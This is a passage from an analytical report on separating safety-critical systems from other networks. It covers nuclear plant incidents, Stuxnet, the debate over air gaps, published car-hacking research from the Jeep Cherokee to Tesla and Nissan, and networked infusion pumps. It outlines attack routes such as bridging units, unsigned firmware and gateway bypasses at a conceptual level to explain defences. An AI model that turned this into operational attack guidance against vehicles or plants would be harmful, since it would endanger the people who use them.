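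No harm followed, partly because there was no fuel in the reactor. The plant had been shut since February 2002, when workers found a 6-by-5-inch hole in the reactor's head. The display system also had an analogue backup, which kept working because it had no software for a worm to infect. The commission did not consider the event significant, because the worm had not affected the systems that control or protect the plant.

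Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, was not satisfied with this. In a letter to the commission's chairman, Markey (2003) wrote that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He asked how the display system could be irrelevant to safety when the industry had introduced it in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where monitoring equipment failed. Matthew Chiramal of the commission told CBS News that operators use the two systems to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, but that neither formally counts as safety equipment.

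This is much like the "non-essential" label on the Swissair entertainment system, which was correct under the rules but left out something that mattered. The commission had good grounds for saying that Slammer could not have caused an accident at Davis-Besse, but operators dealing with an accident from another cause would have been without their main displays for most of an evening. A stray worm is unlikely to arrive on the same day as an accident, but an attacker could time the two to coincide.

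The incident could have been prevented in at least two ways. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. In February 2002 the commission had also sent plants a security order that warned of outside connections bypassing their network protections. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Markey accused them of falsely claiming to have fixed the problem. The commission's notice does not make that accusation, and its account is also consistent with the staff having dealt with the connections they knew about.

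Afterwards, FirstEnergy installed the repair, began filtering traffic into the plant as strictly as traffic into the offices, and set up a process for reviewing new repairs. It also ordered its network staff to document every external connection, which suggests that nobody had a complete list before. According to Markey, the commission found that the company had not violated any requirements. He replied that this might mean the requirements were inadequate.

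### The office update at Hatch

Five years later, a plant had a similar problem with its reactor at full power. At 2:46 p.m. on 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically because the water level in the reactor vessel had dropped too far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) gives the levels relative to a reference mark. The reactor shut down when the water was 3 inches above the mark, and the level kept falling to about 60 inches below it. When it passed 35 inches below, two emergency systems started pumping water in and restored the level. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below the mark, so about 90 inches of water still covered the fuel at the lowest point.

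One of the emergency systems delivered an unsteady flow until the operators took manual control of it, but everything else worked as it should. The report attributes the falling level to a loss of feedwater, the water that replaces what boils off in the vessel, and says a team was still looking for the cause.

The public learned the cause in June from the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008). An engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, had installed a software update on a business network computer used to monitor chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was meant to synchronize data between the two systems. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system as well, and the reactor shut down for 48 hours.

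The two accounts differ on whether the water level actually fell. According to Krebs, the safety systems mistook missing data for a drop. The commission's report describes a real drop, after which emergency pumps refilled the vessel. The report is the better evidence because it came from the plant within hours and gives specific measured levels. The accounts would be consistent if the reset made the control system cut the flow of feedwater, which then lowered the level, but neither states this explicitly.

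Either way, a change on an office computer led to an emergency shutdown. A company spokeswoman, Carrie Phillips, told Krebs that technicians had already found the two-way communication between some office and control computers while looking for security weaknesses, but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that it would synchronise the two machines, or that restarting one would reset the other. As at Davis-Besse, the person who most needed to know about a connection was unaware of it, although others in the organisation knew.

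Southern Company then physically removed all the network connections between the affected servers, much as mechanics later did with the entertainment link on Bombardier's jets. A less drastic fix might have been a one-way link out of the control network. The office computer only needed to receive data to monitor the control system, and a one-way link would have kept its restart from affecting that system.

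Phillips said the malfunction never endangered the plant, and the water levels support her claim. But Joe Weiss, a control systems consultant, told Krebs that a utility may have to spend about $1 million a day on replacement power after an emergency shutdown. He also said that every automatic shutdown relies on the safety systems, with some chance that one of them fails. That concern is reasonable given the unsteady emergency pump at Hatch.

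Weiss also pointed to Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, where Unit 3 shut down in August 2006 after two pumps that circulate the reactor's water failed. Investigators found that excessive traffic on the plant's internal control network had locked up the pumps' controllers. Rushby left this kind of obstruction out of his definition of separation. Even a perfect barrier around the plant would not have helped, because the traffic was already inside.

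None of these incidents involved anyone trying to harm a reactor. Nuclear incidents are probably over-represented in the public record, because nuclear operators have to report unusual events and other industries mostly do not. Weiss expected that non-nuclear plants had experienced similar problems without announcing them.

### Stuxnet and the person who crossed the gap

The worm at Davis-Besse and the reset at Hatch both travelled along cables that somebody could have unplugged. Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant, had no cable to the internet. Malicious code called Stuxnet still damaged some of its centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate isotopes, by interfering with the industrial controllers that ran them.

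The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book on the Stuxnet attack, told a House subcommittee in July 2025 that the attackers could not reach the plant's computers from outside, so they needed an insider to carry the code in (Zetter, 2025, *Fully Operational*). From a computer inside, the code could reach the controllers through the plant's own equipment. Stuxnet probably arrived in late 2007, and nobody identified it until 2010. During that time it showed the engineers recordings of normal readings while it interfered with the machines, and one version disabled the safety system that should have shut down the affected centrifuges.

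Whether the air gap at Natanz failed depends on what "air gap" means. Under Shirey's definition, data crosses an air gap only by hand, which describes what happened quite well. No network seems to have joined Natanz to the internet at any point, yet outsiders could still affect the centrifuges. People tend to assume that outsiders can't affect a system without a network connection, but this doesn't follow if data can be carried in on portable media.

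The gap still made the attack much harder. The attackers had to recruit someone with access and prepare code that could work without their guidance, and they built a makeshift set of centrifuges to test it on. Zetter contrasts this with the many industrial systems that anyone can reach online. In 2013 she wrote about a researcher whose automated scan had found 30,000 internet-connected systems that required no password or other authentication, including two hydroelectric plants in New York and a system controlling ventilation for miners in Romania.

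The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The usual figure of about 1,000 centrifuges comes from a December 2010 estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Iran had replaced about that many machines in late 2009 or early 2010, and the institute thought Stuxnet might be the reason. The number Stuxnet broke could be lower, because the replaced machines were first-generation centrifuges with defective materials, and some would have failed anyway.

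The number of broken centrifuges is a limited measure even of how well the attack met its own aims. Zetter points out that the sabotage came in cycles and affected only some centrifuges each time, which suggests that the attackers wanted slow losses that would look like ordinary malfunctions. Stuxnet also reduced the amount and quality of the enriched uranium, which the count doesn't include.

### Eleven connections on average

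Natanz was unusual in having an air gap. On 25 May 2011, Sean McGurk, who directed the US Department of Homeland Security's centre for coordinating responses to cyberattacks, testified before another House subcommittee. His testimony, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011), became the most quoted evidence on industrial air gaps. McGurk said his department's teams had assessed private companies' networks for weaknesses hundreds of times and had never found a control network separated from the company's office network. They found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

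If the companies had been a random sample, we could be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% of all companies kept the networks apart. Suppose there were 200 assessments, the fewest that "hundreds" allows, and none found a separated network. If 1.5% of all companies had one, the chance of finding none in 200 assessments would be 0.985^200, or about 5%.

But the companies were not a random sample. McGurk told the subcommittee that his department had done 75 risk assessments in the past year, all "completely voluntary" and requested by industry. Some of the companies had called because they were dealing with an intrusion. They ranged from a firm with seven employees to some of the largest corporations in the country. He did not say whether the hundreds of sites had come to be assessed in the same way, but presumably they had.

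It is hard to tell which way this biases the result. A company that has found an intruder is more likely than most to have a vulnerable network, and a company with a real air gap might see no reason to ask for help. On the other hand, companies that volunteer for an inspection may care more about security than those that don't, so the ones that stayed away may have been worse. The 1.5% figure is therefore not very reliable, but the selection would have to be very odd to produce hundreds of connected networks if separated ones were common.

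McGurk also did not define a direct connection. Some of the 11 may have had good firewalls, and others may have been forgotten modems. As with the Boeing 787, a connection is not in itself a flaw. However, his figures do refute the no-connection claim at every site his teams visited.

Having many connections is a problem even when each one is good. A link is secure, in this sense, if nobody gets through it improperly in a given year. If each of *n* links is secure with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are secure is *pⁿ*. With 11 links at 0.95 each, that chance is 0.57, which leaves a 43% chance that at least one is not secure. Raising each link to 0.99 raises the chance that all 11 are secure to 0.90. A site with 250 links at 0.99 each has only a 0.08 chance that all are secure. For that site to reach 0.90, each link would need to fail no more than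 about once in 2,400 years.

The values 0.95 and 0.99 are illustrations, because nobody has measured how often such links fail. The assumption that links fail independently is also doubtful. Links at the same company often use the same model of firewall, and the same people maintain them, so one missed update may open several at once. The table shows how much the answer could change if we drop only this assumption.

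| Links | Chance that each is secure | All secure, if failures are independent | All secure, if every link fails together | All secure, if failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0 |

Shared causes of failure make it more likely that all the links are secure, whereas they made the lift's two brakes less safe. The lift is in danger only when both brakes fail, but a network with 11 links is open when any one of them fails, so it is better for the link failures to happen together. Suppose there is a 4% chance that one shared mistake opens all 11 links, and that otherwise each link has a 1.04% chance of failing independently. Each link is still secure with probability 0.95, but the probability that all 11 are secure is now about 0.86 instead of 0.57.

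So the figure of 0.57 may well be too pessimistic for accidents, but it may be too optimistic for attacks, because an attacker can try one link after another and needs only one to work. The calculation also includes only the links that someone has counted. If FirstEnergy's engineers had done it in 2002, they would probably have left out the consultant's line.

### Byres and the myth of the air gap

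Eric Byres, a controls engineer who specialised in security, used McGurk's figures to argue that industry should stop relying on air gaps. He did so in a blog post (Byres, 2011), in *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth*, and in a 2013 column for Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists.

Byres argues that a plant needs files from outside to keep running. An engineer can isolate the control network for a while by unplugging its cable to the offices, but then a consultant sends control software that fixes a costly fault, a software company issues a security patch for the program staff use to read manuals, or the laboratory has a new recipe for the product. Staff bring these files to the plant floor by memory stick, laptop or modem. In his view, removing the network connection only creates new routes that are harder to manage and just as easy to infect.

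He had some support from manufacturers. Siemens, whose controllers Stuxnet had attacked, recommended an air gap in a security notice and withdrew the advice some months later. Byres reported that he could not find the term in the engineering guides of any major supplier. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because suppliers earn money from products that exchange data with the rest of a business, and their guides describe those products whether or not a plant could do without them. Byres had an interest too, since his blog appeared on the website of Tofino Security, a maker of industrial firewalls.

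Byres also thought that believing in the gap was itself dangerous. He quoted Chris Blask, the head of another industrial security company, who considered this belief a greater risk than any of the technical weaknesses specialists had identified at a recent meeting. That is plausible, because people who think nothing can reach a machine have little reason to update or monitor it. It is harder to show that the belief has caused a particular incident. At Davis-Besse, for example, engineers did not install the patch because they had not heard of it.

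A reader of Byres's follow-up post in *SCADA Security* described an old control system they had worked with that was only partly isolated. Its two computers had no link to any other network, and staff made backups on new blank discs and never brought in used ones. But the plant also sent operating data to the company's records over a separate line, which connected directly to the controllers and, for convenience, ran through the office network. This left the controllers, which ran the equipment, without an air gap, even though the computers had something close to one.

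Paul Ferguson, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, objected to the argument. Byres had cited him as a supporter of air gaps, but Ferguson replied that the quotation was four years old and that he now thought physical separation unworkable for most operators. He still maintained that a gap "sure does remove a vast amount of the threat", and he called it disingenuous to say that separation cannot be done. Stuxnet supports his claim about the threat, given the trouble its makers took to get across a gap.

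People disagree partly because they define "air gap" differently. Byres used it for the idea that a critical system can be completely isolated from the outside world, which a single memory stick disproves. If the term means only that no network joins two systems, then air gaps exist and do some good, and the question is whether a plant can keep one for years while its staff get their work done. McGurk's figures suggest that most companies either could not or did not try.

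### What nuclear plants kept separate

The best case against Byres comes from nuclear safety systems. When the news about Davis-Besse came out in 2003, the regulator said its rules require safety-related systems "to be isolated or have send-only communication" with other systems, according to the news site OODA Loop (2003). Send-only communication is a one-way link out of the safety system.

Byres made a cautious exception for nuclear plants, writing that he was "led to believe" that their reactor control systems were truly air-gapped. This was too generous, because in 2008 a control system at Hatch had full two-way communication with the office network. His description was closer to the truth for protection systems, which shut the reactor down. Slammer flooded the plant network at Davis-Besse without affecting them, and at Hatch they responded correctly when the control system did not. Two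 incidents cannot prove that a barrier is sound, but they show that the separation held at sites where ordinary networking failed, which is stronger evidence than a certificate could provide.

The regulator later extended strict protection to more of the plant. A federal rule now requires operators to protect the computers that perform safety, security and emergency functions. NEI (2010), a model plan from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, summarises the duty as "high assurance" that these systems are adequately protected against cyberattacks. The wording is weaker than the FAA's requirement for the 787, which had to prevent all harmful effects, but nuclear plants went further in separating their networks. Regulatory Guide 5.71, published by the commission in January 2010, describes one acceptable layout, in which the operator sorts the plant's digital systems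 into levels, puts the safety systems in the innermost one, and lets data flow only outwards from the two innermost levels.

One-way links work in these plants because office staff, engineers and the regulator all want readings from the reactor, while the safety system needs almost nothing from them. The part that enforces the direction can be simple hardware, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so a mistake in an office computer's software cannot reverse it. One engineer who commented on Byres's follow-up post had used data diodes for this reason at a site whose managers had banned any connection between the plant and the business but still wanted the plant's data.

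The same one-way link would suit many ordinary factories less well. A plant that changes its recipes every week has to let instructions in, and a supplier cannot repair a controller remotely through a link that only sends data out. Even where the link is suitable, it blocks only attacks that would come through it. Another commenter on Byres's blog called the data diode "the most expensive air gap of all" and correctly objected that it does not remove the threat of attacks like Stuxnet. A safety system behind a one-way link still needs an occasional software change, which a person has to bring in by hand. The operator then has to control who may do that, where the file comes from and which laptop or memory stick carries it.

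## Entertainment units and driving controls in cars, 2010 to 2026

Nuclear plants could connect a safety system to other networks through a one-way link because the system needed almost no outside input. In a car, the brakes, engine and steering constantly exchange messages with the rest of the vehicle, so carmakers have relied on internal barriers that let some traffic through. Since 2010, researchers have repeatedly crossed these barriers in different models.

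### Many computers on shared wires

A car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, each controlling a part such as the brakes, the airbags or the windows. They exchange messages over a data bus, usually a Controller Area Network, or *CAN bus*, which the German supplier Bosch introduced in 1986. When one unit sends a message, every unit on the same bus receives it. Each message carries a number that identifies its subject, such as wheel speed, and each unit uses the messages it needs and ignores the rest.

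Nothing in an ordinary CAN message proves who sent it, so a brake controller cannot tell a real message from an imitation sent by the radio. A checksum, a figure calculated from the message's contents, lets the receiving unit detect damage from electrical noise, but any unit can calculate a correct checksum for a false message. The subject number also decides which unit goes first when two start sending at once. A unit that kept sending urgent messages could therefore hold up all the others, much as excess traffic locked up the pump controllers at Browns Ferry. The design was reasonable for a closed set of parts that one manufacturer had chosen.

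Makers usually put the driving functions on a fast bus and the comfort functions, such as seats, doors and music, on a slower, cheaper one. This leaves room on the fast bus for messages that have to arrive on time and keeps a faulty seat heater from blocking messages to the brakes. Some information still has to cross between the buses. For example, the radio needs the car's speed to get louder as the car speeds up. At least one unit therefore has to be connected to both buses.

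Karl Koscher and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, tested this arrangement in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). They bought two cars of the same 2009 model, connected a laptop to the internal network, and ran tests first with the cars standing still and later on a closed runway. From the laptop they could stop the engine, apply individual brakes, and prevent the driver from braking.

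The standard for these in-car networks treated the fast bus as more trusted than the slow one. A gateway between them was supposed to accept new software only from the fast bus, so that nobody on the slow bus could take it over. In the cars Koscher and colleagues tested, the official gateway was the unit that ran the lights and locks. But the unit that provided the built-in phone connection, used for crash reports and roadside help, was also connected to both buses. It did not count as a gateway, and it accepted new software only from the slow bus, the reverse of what the standard intended. The researchers loaded their own software into it from the slow bus, and it then relayed messages to the fast one. The phone unit was a bridging component that bypassed the official gateway, which had nothing wrong with it.

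Critics replied that anyone who can plug a laptop into a car can also cut its brake lines. In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues at the same universities called this objection justified in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* and looked for ways in from outside. They were able to take control of the car through any of four routes, without direct access to its internal network: mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, hands-free Bluetooth and the cellular connection.

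Checkoway and colleagues acknowledge that taking over a CD player alone would achieve little, but they explain that car media systems are usually connected to the CAN bus. Makers connect them so that they can play warning chimes and display messages, or so that mechanics can update every unit by the same route. A mechanic's laptop also bridges outside networks and the car's own, because it is typically online and plugs into a diagnostic port that US law requires in every car and that usually connects directly to the main buses.

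The researchers did not name the car. In 2015 Wired identified it as a Chevrolet Impala and reported that its maker, General Motors, had taken almost five years to protect such cars fully, partly because it could not at first update their software remotely.

### The second chip in the Jeep Cherokee

Manufacturers were less worried by attacks that needed a cable than by attacks over radio. In 2013, after the American researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had controlled a Ford and a Toyota through a cable, Toyota said it believed its systems were robust and secure, and that it and the rest of the industry were focusing on how to "prevent hacking from a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle". Valasek and Miller (2015) quote this statement in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* and explain that such claims made them want to show a wireless attack on an unmodified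 car.

They compared the layouts of many models, then chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. It had many wireless connections, a simple internal network, and computer-assisted steering and braking. It was also within their budget.

The Jeep had one CAN bus for driving and one for comfort, and its entertainment unit was connected to both. Valasek and Miller's list of the units on the comfort bus marks the radio "Not a Bridge", a note that presumably came from the maker's documentation. In normal use the note was accurate. Inside the entertainment unit, a main computer ran the screen and the phone connection, and a second chip handled communication with the buses. Only the second chip could send driving messages, and its software restricted what the main computer could send through it, so Fiat Chrysler in effect had a guarded connection inside a single dashboard unit.

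However, the main computer could also update the second chip's software, and the second chip did not check who had written the update. After taking over the main computer through the cellular network, the researchers replaced the second chip's software with a version that sent any message they chose. The untrusted side could therefore rewrite its own gateway, a weakness that researchers also found in some hospital infusion pumps with a similar two-part design. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) thinks that he and Valasek would have stopped at showing they could take over the entertainment unit if the second chip had verified its software.

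In July 2015 they demonstrated the attack to a Wired reporter who was driving the Jeep on a Missouri highway. They disabled the transmission, and the reporter had to stop and restart the car to make the transmission work again, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). At lower speeds they could also stop the engine or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

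Some of these limits came from defences in the driving units. When the Jeep's brake controller received contradictory instructions about an emergency stop, it switched off automatic collision braking, whereas the Toyota Prius in the pair's earlier tests had braked. A year later, the pair got past some of the limits and made the same Jeep turn sharply at speed (Fowler, 2016). However, they had a laptop plugged into the car for that test.

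### Eighteen months from warning to recall

Fiat Chrysler had known about the way into the radio since early 2014. The dates below come from Valasek and Miller and from a chronology that Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US (2015), sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside security test finds that the radio accepts commands from unauthenticated senders and that its firewall is "widely open by default" |
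| July 2014 | Fiat Chrysler starts building 2015 models with the opening closed and a stricter firewall |
| October 2014 | Valasek and Miller tell the company about the exposed service |
| March 2015 | They report that they can replace the second chip's software and send any message to the buses |
| May 2015 | They report that the service is open to the cellular network as well as Wi-Fi |
| 16 July 2015 | The company releases new software for cars already on the road |
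| 21 July 2015 | Wired publishes its article, and NHTSA asks the company for a recall |
| 23 July 2015 | The company files the recall, as the cellular provider finishes blocking the route across the country |

Owners of 2013 and 2014 models waited a year longer for a repair than buyers of new cars. In its chronology, the company gave no reason for the delay. Until March 2015 it could have believed that an intruder in the radio would get no further than the second chip, which would have made the problem look like a matter of privacy and nuisance. It then learned that an intruder could get further, but the delay continued for another four months.

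FCA US's public statements were mostly accurate but could mislead. In its *Statement* (2015), issued on 24 July, the company wrote that "No defect has been found" and that the manipulation had required "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle". The researchers did need that access to prepare the attack, and spent about a year with Miller's own Jeep, but the attack itself worked on unmodified cars anywhere in the United States without anyone touching them. Many readers would probably have concluded that an attacker had to get into their car first.

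FCA US's *Unhacking the hack* (2015), published the same day, said the company had "proactively opened a dialogue with NHTSA" and then decided on a recall. The company did call the regulator first, on 15 July, but to announce a service bulletin and letters to customers. NHTSA asked for the recall six days later. An internal FCA US committee then decided that the weakness was not legally a defect, but that the company would do the recall anyway.

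FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017) puts the number of recalled cars at 1,416,903. Valasek and Miller estimated that hundreds of thousands were open to the attack, so the recall figure is better read as an upper limit. The company mailed owners a memory stick with the new software. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 cars (98.6%) as repaired, but only about 75% had been repaired nine months after the recall began.

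The repair closed the opening in the radio and made its firewall refuse outside connections by default. Fiat Chrysler does not mention the second chip in its recall report or chronology. Valasek and Miller confirmed that an updated car no longer accepted incoming connections, but they did not study the update in detail. The public record therefore does not show whether the repair also strengthened the barrier between the entertainment unit and the brakes.

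### The supplier's other customers, and the owners' lawsuit

Harman, an American audio company, made the Jeep's entertainment unit and also supplied other carmakers. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether those companies' cars had the same weakness. The agency estimated that about 2.8 million vehicles contained a Harman system of some kind, according to Consumerist's *Regulators Investigating Harman Kardon After Remote Hack Of Jeep* (2015). Harman's chief executive, Dinesh Paliwal, denied that its other radios had the flaw. Claims Journal's *Jeep Flaw Not Reflected in Radios Supplied to Other Automakers, Harman Says* (2015) quotes him comparing the Jeep to a house with "full security" and an open door.

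NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2016 and largely agreed with him. Hackett (2016) reported in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* that the regulator found the other cars had several layers of security and "partitioned communication domains", and that their Harman units interacted differently with the rest of the vehicle. If so, similar units from one supplier were dangerous in one maker's cars but not in another's, so nobody can judge an isolation claim by testing the entertainment unit alone.

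NHTSA based this finding on technical information supplied by companies and did not report trying to attack the cars. In 2018 researchers at the Dutch security company Computest announced that they had got into Harman units in a Volkswagen Golf and an Audi A3 over Wi-Fi. They stopped before trying the gateway that protected the driving controls, so their work does not show whether an attacker could have got past it.

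Owners of the recalled cars sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman over the design, which they called "radically unsafe". Their expert argued that the cars should have had secure gateways, intrusion detection, and six separate CAN bus segments instead of two. A federal court in Illinois let the case proceed for owners in three states, but a new judge dismissed it in March 2020. *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al* (Yandle, 2020) held that the owners lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, because they had not shown any actual injury. Nobody had attacked their cars, and they had not sold them at a loss.

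Yandle also wrote that it was unclear whether the system was defective, since any product could be made safer and the owners' expert had accepted that "vulnerabilities happen". But she said she could not rule on the merits. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because the owners had offered no evidence that they had overpaid, according to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022). No court has therefore decided whether it was acceptable to separate the radio from the brakes with only one unverified chip.

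### Gateways, signed software and Regulation 155

The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, went beyond the recall and advised carmakers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment, diagnostic and remote communication systems, or to carefully limit access between them. Many carmakers added a dedicated gateway, a separate unit between the buses that outsiders might reach and the ones used for driving. Fiat Chrysler began fitting one in its 2018 models, roughly as the owners' expert had wanted.

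A gateway helps only if intruders cannot rewrite its software, so makers use *signed software*. The maker signs each release with a secret key. The unit in the car checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures, and refuses any software that fails the check. Some makers also add a short authentication code to important CAN messages so that a brake controller can reject forgeries. The code provides the proof of sender that CAN messages otherwise lack, but every unit involved needs a secret key, and an intruder who takes over one of these units can still send messages that pass the check.

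In June 2020, a United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to run a system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them, test the results, and keep watching for attacks after the sale. An approval authority checks this before the cars can be sold. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not want to redesign an old model to comply.

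The regulation's annex lists threats, such as false messages and tampered updates, and measures against them, but does not prescribe a network layout. This makes the regulation closer to what Airbus wanted from the FAA in 2007 than to the absolute ban on harmful effects that the FAA imposed on the 787. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates.

The United States does not take part in this approval scheme. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the guidance from NHTSA (2022), which has a section on segmentation and isolation, is voluntary.

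### What researchers found when they tested the gateways

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, attacked Tesla's Model S in 2016. The car had a gateway between its screens and its driving controls. *Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, reports that the group got in by Wi-Fi or the cellular network and worked through several of the car's systems, including the gateway, both when the car was parked and when someone was driving it. *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that the attackers reached the CAN bus because of a flaw in how the gateway validated its software. Miller describes both this gateway and the Jeep's as ones that the attackers could simply reprogram.

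Tesla repaired the flaws over the air, without owners having to do anything, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to send its repair by post. Tesla also introduced signed software. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that Tesla's technology chief, JB Straubel, called it "what the world needs to move towards" and said the company had been working on it for months before Keen's attack hurried the release.

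The following summer, Keen Security Lab announced in *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) that it had bypassed the new signature check and again sent messages of its choice to the driving units of a Tesla with up-to-date software. Tesla repaired those flaws as well. The check had still made the attack harder, because the attackers first had to find an error in it.

In 2018 the same laboratory published a study of several BMW models that reported 14 flaws in the entertainment unit, the phone unit and the central gateway. This time the researchers did not have to replace the gateway's software. They used diagnostic messages, which they could send remotely and which the gateway had to forward so that workshops could examine and test the other units. It was difficult to distinguish an intruder's messages from a mechanic's. BMW confirmed the findings and distributed repairs.

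Tesla's later Model 3 has a security gateway between its multimedia side and its vehicle side, according to the French security company Synacktiv (2023). Synacktiv's researchers competed in March 2023 in Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working attacks on products. Four months later the organiser published a gateway flaw that had emerged at the contest. An error during updates let attackers bypass the signature check, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023). Attackers had to take over the entertainment system before they could use the flaw.

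Another Model 3 flaw, which needed no such first step, was in the unit that receives signals from the tyre-pressure sensors. Checkoway and colleagues had listed these signals in 2011 as one of the ways into a car. An attacker near the car could take over the unit by radio and then send any message to the vehicle's CAN bus, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). The gateway that protects the car from its screen does not stop an attacker who starts on the other side of it. Tesla learned of the flaw in March 2024 and fixed it in a software release about a year before the flaw became public. Zero Day Initiative does not describe what the messages could have done to a moving car.

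In the most serious demonstration of 2025, PCAutomotive, a security company based in Budapest, presented a remote attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf at a conference in April. Its researchers entered through Bluetooth in the entertainment unit, moved from the main processor to a second chip that handled the CAN bus, and found poor filtering between the car's buses. They could turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. Nissan confirmed that the company had contacted it but declined to describe its countermeasures. Ten years after the Jeep attack, a mass-market car still had only one chip between its entertainment computer and the driving controls. This time, however, the researchers could not just replace the second chip's software and needed a programming error in it.

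In January 2026, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Tokyo, a French team took over a Tesla entertainment system through its USB port. The entry did not involve the car's driving controls.

### How much the gateways have helped

The gateways have made it harder to get from the entertainment unit to the brakes. In the Jeep, only a chip that accepted any software stood in the way. In a Model 3, the attackers needed one flaw to take over the screen and a second, independent flaw in the gateway's signature check. Miller's remark that he would have given up is good evidence of the added difficulty, because he had the skill, time and motive to continue.

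But part of the problem has moved to places that a gateway does not cover or cannot fully block, such as software updates, workshop diagnostics, and wireless receivers on the driving side. As an invented example, suppose that each year there is a 50% chance that somebody finds a way into a model's entertainment unit and a 10% chance that somebody finds a way past its gateway. If the two are independent, the gateway cuts the chance of a complete route from 50% to 5%. Adding a wireless receiver on the driving side, with its own 5% chance of a flaw, raises the chance of at least one route to the driving controls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, and even a perfect gateway would only bring that down to 5%. At that point the maker would gain more from examining the receiver than from improving the gateway again.

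The record of the industry as a whole is much harder to judge. Miller complained in 2019 that makers did not publish which cars had gateways or which units checked their software, and he suspected that they did not tell each other either. Tesla appears so often in the public record partly because it cooperates. It supplied Synacktiv with two entertainment units and gave the team login keys for its own hardware after an earlier contest. A maker with no published flaws may have better cars, or fewer people may have looked for flaws in them. The tests so far also provide little evidence about Regulation 155, because they mostly cover cars designed before it applied.

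### No confirmed attack on a moving car

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on cars they owned or had permission to use. There seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal or a state taking over the steering, brakes or engine of a moving car through its network.

After the Jeep recall, NHTSA looked for cases of hacking. Its closing summary, reproduced in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, lists 30 complaints or reports of theft or odd behaviour that owners thought might be due to hacking, 26 of them made after the Wired article appeared. Most concerned things like the radio or the air conditioning, three involved stalled engines, and one involved sudden acceleration. None matched the steering and braking effects that the researchers had shown, and NHTSA did not confirm hacking in any of them. Five years later, Yandle found that the researchers' demonstration was the only known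 attack on the recalled cars.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an attack might leave few traces. Miller writes that he and Valasek attacked their Jeep hundreds of times, that the car never reported a problem to its manufacturer, and that the attack left "almost no forensic evidence". Investigators of an ordinary-looking crash might not have known what to look for. But an attack on many cars at once would have been hard to miss, and few people would have had a reason to spend a year preparing an attack on a single car.

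Criminals have abused cars' electronics in more modest ways. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars through devices that the dealer had installed to enforce loan payments. The devices could keep a parked car from starting but could not stop a moving one. More recently, thieves have stolen cars by connecting a device to CAN wiring that they can reach from outside and imitating the unit that reports a valid key. This works because CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them, a weakness that Koscher and colleagues described in 2010. Critics at the time had considered attacks that required a wired connection unrealistic.

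## Infusion pumps and hospital networks, 2014 to 2026

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many pumps connect to the hospital's wireless network, so they have one part that outsiders might reach and another that can injure the patient. In 2014 the American security researcher Billy Rios reported flaws in a pump made by Hospira, a US company that is now part of Pfizer. By his account, Hospira replied that the two parts were separate, but he found a cable joining them.

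### How a networked pump is built

A pump's main board runs the motor that pushes the fluid. A communications module, either inside the case or in an attachment such as a dock or battery pack, connects the pump to the network. The pump also stores a *drug library*, a table of the hospital's dose limits for each drug.

Suppose the limit for a drug is 10 milligrams an hour, and a nurse types 50 instead of 5. The pump sounds an alarm, but it would not if someone had raised the limit in its drug library to 100. Changing the library this way removes a protection against mistakes, though it doesn't change any dose by itself.

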